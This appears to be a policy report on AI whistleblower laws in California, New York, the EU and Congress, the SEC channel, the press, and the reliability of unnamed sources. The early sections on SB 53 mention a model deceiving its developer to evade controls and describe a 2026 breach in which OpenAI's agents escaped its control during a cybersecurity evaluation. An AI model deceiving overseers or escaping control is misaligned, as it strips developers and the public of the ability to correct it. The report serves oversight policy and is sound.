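SB 53 also requires companies to report on themselves. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

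The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the best-known AI incident of the year, yet OpenAI could argue that it met none of these definitions. OpenAI's agents escaped its control, but public accounts of the breach mention no deaths or injuries. The breach might still count as deception, but it began during a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception for evaluations applied. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies.

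New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also publish safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. But it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during the incidents of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and requires independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

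The public will learn only a little from these systems. California's first report on critical safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must start reporting on employees' disclosures from the same date. Both reports will contain anonymised totals, so readers might learn, for example, that companies reported seven incidents, but not which companies or what happened.

### The European Union

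The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The office has the technical staff and legal powers to check reports, including by demanding information from developers and evaluating their models.

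The EU's whistleblower directive, like the usual American rule, protects reports of breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, so ignoring a grave danger can be a breach. Europe has closed much of the gap in protection by making more dangerous conduct illegal, whereas Grassley's bill would protect people who report dangerous conduct that remains legal.

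Most employees of frontier developers work in the United States, where the directive gives them little protection. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but European law is unlikely to stop her employer from firing her, so her main protection would be anonymity.

### The SEC

The SEC's whistleblower programme is the only channel here that pays. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the tipster can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Tipsters can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone punished before filing isn't covered.

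But the SEC enforces securities law, so a safety concern has to involve a possible securities violation, as Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook did. The tester in the hospital example would need evidence that her company had misled investors about the model, which is a different question from whether the model is dangerous.

The SEC also publishes figures, unlike most of the newer channels. In the year to September 2024 it received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 people. The awards mostly concerned tips from earlier years, so dividing recipients by tips doesn't give a success rate. Still, few people who file can expect a reward, and those who get one usually wait years.

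The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, but according to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010. Grassley's AI bill would send complaints first to the Department of Labor, whose narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley led to those dismissals. A worker could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days.

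### Company policies

Companies can offer more than the law requires. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI already had its anonymous Integrity Line. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that OpenAI had updated its whistleblower policy after similar steps by Anthropic.

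The site also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin non-profit, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The Information doesn't name the company, so the letter isn't evidence against OpenAI or Anthropic.

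The trade secret objection has some force, because an employee who is wrong about a danger may still reveal valuable technical details. But it is stronger against protecting leaks to newspapers than against these laws. SB 53 lets employees report only to officials and colleagues, keeps their reports out of public records, and directs officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. The federal bill also excludes the press. A company that trusts regulators with its incident reports has little reason to consider its employees' reports to the same regulators much riskier.

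The great advantage of an internal channel is that the people who receive the report can fix the problem the same day. But they may also be the people who caused it, as the reported warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach suggest.

### Proposals in Congress

Grassley's bill would give a worker who wins her case her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Its ban on contractual waivers also covers forced arbitration, the procedure Meta used against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly because courts disagree about unvested shares, which can matter far more than salary to a senior researcher.

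Gitau and colleagues also found a gap that became more important after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. Staff at outside evaluators such as METR may see evidence that a developer has misreported its test results. But the federal bill doesn't clearly protect them from the developer, because they work for the evaluator, often under a partnership in which the developer pays nothing. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Protecting OpenAI's own staff when they report to outside evaluators would need a different change, because neither the federal bill nor SB 53 lists evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

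Sayidali and colleagues praise Grassley's June 2026 amendment to the annual defence bill for covering contractors, but his original bill already covered them. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress hadn't finished the bill by early December. A House subcommittee also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department that would include protected disclosures, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

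Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a weaker proposal. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which they hadn't yet formally introduced, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Trahan's office, the sponsors wrote that the act would turn leading state whistleblower laws into a national standard. But the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection only for people who report violations of federal AI law. It mentions no protection for people who report dangers that break no law, which both SB 53 and Grassley's bill offer to some extent.

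For three years, the draft would also block state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. If that included SB 53's whistleblower clauses, some employees in California would lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, with no equivalent right to replace it.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower section. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of a ban on state rules about transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary doesn't include whistleblower rules among those banned, so SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive.

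The FRONTIER Act covers incidents better. According to the summary, which doesn't mention death or injury, loss of control would count as a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it has good reason to believe one has occurred, and sets fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action.

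### How the press compares

Each route is strong where another is weak, as a comparison of five features shows.

| | Company hotline | Regulator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months, depending on managers | Often months or years | Usually days or weeks |
| Checking of evidence | Full access to records, but the company investigates itself | Can often demand documents and testimony | Other sources and the company's reply, with no power to demand records |
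| Protection of the source | Anonymity, if the system works, and some legal protection | Legal protection, within each statute's limits | A promise of anonymity, but little legal protection |
| Public visibility | None | Usually none until officials act | Immediate |
| Power to compel a remedy | Complete, if managers agree to use it | Fines, lawsuits and sometimes orders | None |

Kelsey Piper's reporting and a complaint to the SEC both challenged OpenAI's exit agreements. The company backed down within six days of Piper's first article, while the SEC hasn't announced a result from the complaint, which it received the following month. But an SEC order could have fined OpenAI and stopped it from bringing the disputed clauses back, neither of which Piper could do.

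The press also serves people whom the statutes exclude. Piper could report the threat to her sources' equity without establishing that they were covered employees or that the threat met a threshold of 50 casualties. An editor asks whether a story is true and important, and that test reflects the seriousness of a danger better than a test of legality does. But a source may lose her job without any remedy if the company identifies her.

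### Who detects corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on how wrongdoing comes to light is about fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies' own management did not reveal, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%.

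Of the employees who came forward and whom the economists could name, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Employees revealed 41% of the fraud cases in healthcare, where someone who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large enough to suggest that rewards help, though healthcare may differ in other ways, such as how many people handle the bills.

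The study's general lesson probably applies to AI, since formal supervisors found few of the frauds and AI companies have had fewer such supervisors, but the exact proportions don't. The study covered large companies with outside investors, audited accounts and analysts who followed them, while most frontier developers were private companies until recently. Fraud also leaves financial records, and courts can decide whether it happened, whereas people may still dispute how dangerous a model is after seeing the same test results.

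The study's separate shares for employees and the media are also hard to apply to AI. Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, probably because someone inside the company passed them on. If so, the insider and the reporter who got Meta to confirm the document both contributed to the discovery, and researchers who credit only one will undercount the other. The German wiki is different because outside researchers found the agents' activity without an insider's help.

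The finding about rewards is the most useful for legislators. Most AI employees have a strong financial reason to stay quiet because they hold shares that could lose value if their company gets into trouble. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would pay them for reporting problems. Julie Menin's proposal in New York City would, but only for reports that lead to a penalty.

### Using both routes

A whistleblower can go to both officials and reporters, and several of the most effective disclosures used both channels. Haugen and the insiders who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts got some legal protection from their formal complaints, and press coverage made it harder for officials to ignore them.

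Press coverage can also come before an official investigation, as it did with Meta's chatbot rules. A reporter often learns just enough to describe a document, while an official with a subpoena can get the rest of the file.

American law makes it risky to report to a regulator and then talk to a journalist, because the report doesn't protect the later conversation. The EU directive treats going public as a last resort. It generally protects a whistleblower who goes public after reporting to the authorities if they haven't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects her if she goes public at once because she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authorities would probably fail to act or would expose her to retaliation.

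Gitau and colleagues propose a similar rule for Grassley's bill. The bill would give OpenAI's right-to-warn signatories much of what they asked of companies in 2024, and it would also help the tester who called the FDA. Under the proposed rule, she might have to wait for the agency's answer before going to the press if the hospitals hadn't started using the model, but she could call a newspaper the same day if patients were already receiving the wrong dose.

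## How accounts from unnamed sources go wrong

A tester who calls a newspaper about a wrong dose will probably ask the reporter not to name her. Readers then can't judge how much she saw or whether she has a grudge. Her account may be wrong for the same reasons as anyone else's, but outsiders will find the mistake harder to trace. Documents and named authors also mislead people. The best-known error in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, for example, began with a table from a Chilean water service.

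### A misread number

Google had told Chile's environmental agency that its planned data centre in Cerrillos could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote in the book that this was more than a thousand times what the town's entire population of about 88,000 consumed.

Andy Masley runs an organisation in Washington for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, reproduced the calculation from Hao's endnotes:

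1. At 169 litres a second, the data centre could use 5,329,584,000 litres a year.
2. According to the water service, Cerrillos used 5,097,946 litres in 2019.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,045.

The water service's number was in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the residents had used about 5.1 billion litres. The correct ratio is 1.045, which means the data centre could have used about 5% more water than the residents.

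Masley became suspicious when he divided Hao's total by the population and got about 0.16 litres per resident per day, too little to keep anyone alive. The corrected figure is about 159 litres, close to the 180 that Masley gives as the Chilean average.

Hao had also found the number strange. Discussing it with Masley in the comments under the post, she explained that it came from a freedom of information request for the total in litres. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the water service whether it had answered in cubic metres by mistake, but nobody replied. They then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the number, and Hao used it.

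Hao looked into it again after Masley's post, and on 17 December she published a correction with the full arithmetic, thanked him and took responsibility (Hao, 2025). The sentence now reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She also corrected a passage about AI's water use worldwide, in which she had written "consume" for water that data centres and power plants withdraw. According to the study she cited, only about a tenth of that water evaporates.

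Masley had made a larger claim, that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500. He assumed that the data centre would draw only about a fifth of its permitted maximum, as a Google site in Oregon does. Hao refused to lower her figure in this way because the data centre did not exist yet and companies sometimes ask for more water later. Her phrase "could use" is defensible, though readers ought to know that 169 litres was a maximum. The unit error is beyond dispute, but the rest of Masley's factor of 4,500 depends on his forecast of the site's water use. He also miscalculated, converting 3.8 million litres a day into 1.767 billion a year instead of about 1.39 billion.

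The corrected figure is still large for a city in a long drought, as the magazine Undark (2025) pointed out in an article first published by WIRED. But the correction has been misreported. The introduction to a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) says it will explain why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". Hao had actually underestimated the residents' water use when comparing it with that of one planned building.

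### One engineer's opinion

On 4 May 2023 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo under the title "We Have No Moat". In business, a *moat* is a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo's author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, because outsiders were rapidly improving open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Much of their work used LLaMA, a Meta model that had leaked two months earlier. He wrote that these outsiders were doing things with $100 and a small model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a model about forty times the size.

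Patel and Ahmad (2023), who published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warned that it was only one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The next day Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. An unnamed source told them that Google staff had shared the memo thousands of times. The sharing shows that staff were interested in the memo, but not that they agreed with it, let alone that Google's executives did.

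Other writers made the memo sound more official than it was. Google confirmed to NBC that it was authentic but cautioned that it contained one person's thoughts. Futurism repeated the caution but wrongly called Sernau "a Google exec". Search Engine Journal put part of his argument under the heading "Scale of Open Source Scares Google". Sernau wanted Google to change its strategy, which gave him a reason to stress the danger of keeping it.

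Later that month, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that Congress create an agency to license powerful AI models. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* used his testimony and the memo to argue that he wanted Congress to protect OpenAI from open-source competitors. That suspicion is reasonable without the memo, because licences often favour established companies. The memo adds little support, because Sernau worked at Google and was writing about OpenAI as an outsider.

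Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also used the memo. The launch document for its market review, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), is dated the day the memo was published, so the memo can't have prompted the review. The CMA's full report that September cited the memo three times. Two footnotes cite it as an ordinary source for technical claims, such as that new methods had made it cheaper to adapt open-source models. The third citation attributes the argument about competition to "a Google engineer" and makes clear that this was the author's view.

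The third footnote treats the memo properly. Readers of the other two have to follow the link to learn that the source was one engineer's leaked opinion. The mistake probably did little harm, because the CMA had also consulted companies in the market and concluded that nobody yet knew whether open-source models would keep up.

### Memory and motive in a memoir

Sernau wrote down what he thought at the time, but Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People* more than seven years after leaving Facebook. She had joined in 2011, so some of her memories were over a decade old. Anyone who recreates conversations after that long will get some of the words wrong. She also had a motive to portray executives harshly, because they had fired her, though neither the delay nor the firing shows that she invented anything.

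Meta attacked the book before most people could read it. The company gave Semafor (2025) a document listing details that the New York Times, Wired and others had already reported. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the book a mix of "out-of-date and previously reported claims" and "false accusations about our executives", according to the NZ Herald. He said Meta had fired Wynn-Williams for poor performance and that an investigation had found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded.

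Meta's list of earlier reports partly supports Wynn-Williams's account. If reporters had already found the same details, she is less likely to have misremembered them. The objection that the claims are old also doesn't show that they are false.

Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Poor Prebuttal to “Careless People”* noted that Meta's objections were so broad that the company seemed not to have seen the book. But it also fairly criticized Wynn-Williams's book for being one person's testimony without a single citation, even though she refers to outside documents. Readers who want to check an email she quotes can't look it up.

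Some of the most personal passages in Wynn-Williams's book concern Sheryl Sandberg's behaviour towards her staff. An unnamed former colleague disputed this portrait, telling The Daily Beast that Sandberg was "the least sexualized person" and complaining that nobody had checked facts with Wynn-Williams's former colleagues before publication. But the colleague had nothing to add when asked about the claim that Sandberg had sent an employee to buy lingerie and that the employee came back with $13,000 worth. Because the colleague is anonymous, readers also know less about the colleague's motives than about Wynn-Williams's.

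The publisher replied that the book had been thoroughly edited and vetted. The arbitrator's order prevents Wynn-Williams from repeating her criticisms of Meta, which limits how she can answer her critics in interviews. Her strongest reply was her Senate testimony. She repeated her main claims about China under oath, but the hearing did little to test the private scenes in her book.

The book's reliability varies from passage to passage. Internal documents and sworn testimony support its account of Facebook's plans for China. A conversation that only its author has described is plausible but unconfirmed, and a legislator shouldn't cite it as established fact.

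### An invented whistleblower

On 2 January 2026 a Reddit user called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession about an unnamed food delivery company. He claimed to be a software engineer there and said the company gave its drivers a "desperation score". Supposedly, drivers who accepted every low-paying order scored high, and the software then stopped showing them well-paid ones.

The story was believable because delivery companies had done similar things. DoorDash had kept drivers' tips, and Uber had used a secret system to evade law enforcement. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views.

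Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, contacted the poster. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, he describes what happened next:

1. Newton said he needed to verify the man's identity, and the poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden.
2. The next morning the poster sent an 18-page technical document, marked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas. It fooled Newton at first.
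3. The poster said he had given the document to other reporters too, and asked when Newton would publish.
4. Newton asked for current or former colleagues who could help explain the document. "Not really," the poster answered.
5. Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark in images that Google's AI tools produce. Gemini reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it.
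6. Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The poster wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted his account.

A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also read the document for Newton and found mistakes. He said companies describe their experiments in narrow reports and don't write down sinister plans for exploiting people. The document also supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including those unrelated to the score, which is rare for a real internal document.

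AI-text detectors were less useful. The Verge tried eight on the post, according to TechYes' *Viral reddit delivery app ai scam* (2026). Five classified it as probably AI-written, two as human-written, and one gave no clear result. The watermark check was conclusive only because the hoaxer had used Google's software. A badge made with another company's tool might have passed.

Newton didn't publish the accusations as fact, but Jones (2026) reported in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had already lent them credibility. DoorDash and Uber Eats both denied that the post was about them. DoorDash's head of corporate affairs told Axios that the company wanted anyone reading about the claims to know that they didn't describe DoorDash (*DoorDash responds to AI hoax*, 2026). Because the poster hadn't named a company, these denials were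 weak evidence, since a guilty company would have denied it too.

The hoaxer was not an unnamed source in the proper sense, because Newton didn't know who he was. AP requires a manager to know the source's identity, so it could not have run the story under its own rules even if the forgeries had been perfect. That requirement matters more now that AI can produce such forgeries in minutes. Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found a document like this highly credible, because few people would spend weeks fabricating one to trick a reporter.

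### Why five reports can be worth one

The hoaxer's claim that other reporters had the document pressured Newton to publish quickly. If several reporters had published, readers might have taken their stories as independent confirmation of one another.

An invented example shows how much that mistake matters. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company has skipped a safety test it promised to run. Five newspapers then report that it skipped the test, each citing one unnamed employee. Suppose an employee would confirm such a story to a reporter 60% of the time if it were true. If it were false, she would still confirm it 20% of the time because of a rumour, a misunderstanding or a grudge.

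Out of 100 stories like this, 20 are true and 80 are false. One employee would confirm 12 of the true stories and 16 of the false ones. A single confirmation therefore raises the chance that the story is true from 20% to 43% (12 of the 28 confirmed stories).

If five independent employees confirmed the story, the official could be nearly certain it was true. All five would confirm a true story 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵) and a false one only 0.03% of the time. After allowing for the larger number of false stories, this one has a 98% chance of being true.

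But if all five newspapers spoke to the same employee, the chance is still 43%. The four later reports show that she tells everyone the same thing, and that the first newspaper didn't misquote her.

Usually the official won't know whether the five reports come from five independent people or from one. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the probability that the story is true is only 46%, not the figure of about 70% she might get by averaging the two cases. Five independent people will seldom all confirm even a true story, whereas one person can easily tell five reporters the same thing, so the agreement between the reports is evidence that they share a source. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but the official would learn more by finding out how each employee knows than by finding a sixth newspaper with the same story.

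The corroboration of Hao's water figure probably had this flaw. The people who confirmed it had most likely seen the same table, or recognised the digits without thinking about the unit, because separate estimates of how much water Cerrillos uses wouldn't all have been wrong by a factor of a thousand. Ilya Sutskever's memos about Altman had a similar weakness, because so many of the screenshots in them came from Mira Murati.

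### What researchers have measured

Readers tend to distrust unnamed sources. In *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009), Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson reported an experiment in which unnamed sources made news stories less credible to readers. In 2014, Ivanka Pjesivac and Rachel Rui published an experiment with American and Chinese participants that found the same effect. But in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 18% of American adults said that using unnamed sources was never acceptable, while 67% said journalists should use them only in special cases and 15% said the practice was generally acceptable.

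These studies measure whether readers believe a story rather than whether it is accurate, which is much harder to study. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources, and they reported errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. Some of those errors were matters of emphasis, but the result suggests that naming a source doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers can't easily repeat the survey for unnamed sources, because only the newsroom knows who they are.

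### Why reporters still use them

Many insiders have good reason to hide their names. Most of the named employees in the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales said they had suffered at work for coming forward. Wynn-Williams alleges in the lawsuit Ortutay covered that Meta had her watched. A rule against unnamed sources would leave the public with only the few insiders who can bear such risks and whatever companies choose to announce.

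Some early reports based on unnamed sources proved accurate. Sutskever's deposition confirmed the New York Times' report on Murati's part in Altman's dismissal. OpenAI confirmed much of what newspapers had reported about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account and the hurried tests of GPT-4o.

These successes can't show how often unnamed sources are right, because they were confirmed only after someone with direct knowledge spoke. Many stories are never tested this way. Reuters' report about the Q* letter, for example, is still unconfirmed after three years.

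### What to check before citing an account

A document is most useful once the organisation has confirmed it, as Meta did with its chatbot rules. Google confirmed Sernau's memo just as clearly, but that established only that an engineer had written it. A reporter without confirmation can at least show the document to someone who knows how such companies write, as Newton did.

A source's motive helps readers guess what she left out. An employee who wants her company to slow down may describe every skipped test accurately but not mention the tests it ran. The company's reply can fill some of those gaps, particularly if the reporter sends it specific claims and gives it enough time to answer.

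Corrections work only if readers can find them. Hao's correction is a good model because she printed the new wording, explained the error and showed her arithmetic, though people who own the first printing may never see it. The Verge was less thorough after the delivery hoax. It published a report on the probable forgery, but an earlier post on its site still asked readers to guess which company the confession was about, according to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*.

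Officials make these mistakes too, as Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan did with the Q* story. Before citing an account from an unnamed source, an official or her staff should:

- Find the first report and count the people and documents behind it, ignoring outlets that only repeat it.
- Check whether the source saw the event herself or heard about it from a colleague.
- Look at who wrote any document, when, and whether the organisation adopted it.
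- Redo the arithmetic with the units written out, and convert large totals into an amount per person or per day.
- Read the company's denial for the claims it doesn't mention.
- Search for corrections, including on the author's own website.

This takes an aide an hour or two, and some of the questions will have no public answer. If the claim still depends on one unnamed person, the official can describe it as an allegation and ask the company for the relevant records. An allegation is enough to justify a letter or a hearing, but she would need the records before using the claim to justify a fine or the wording of a law.
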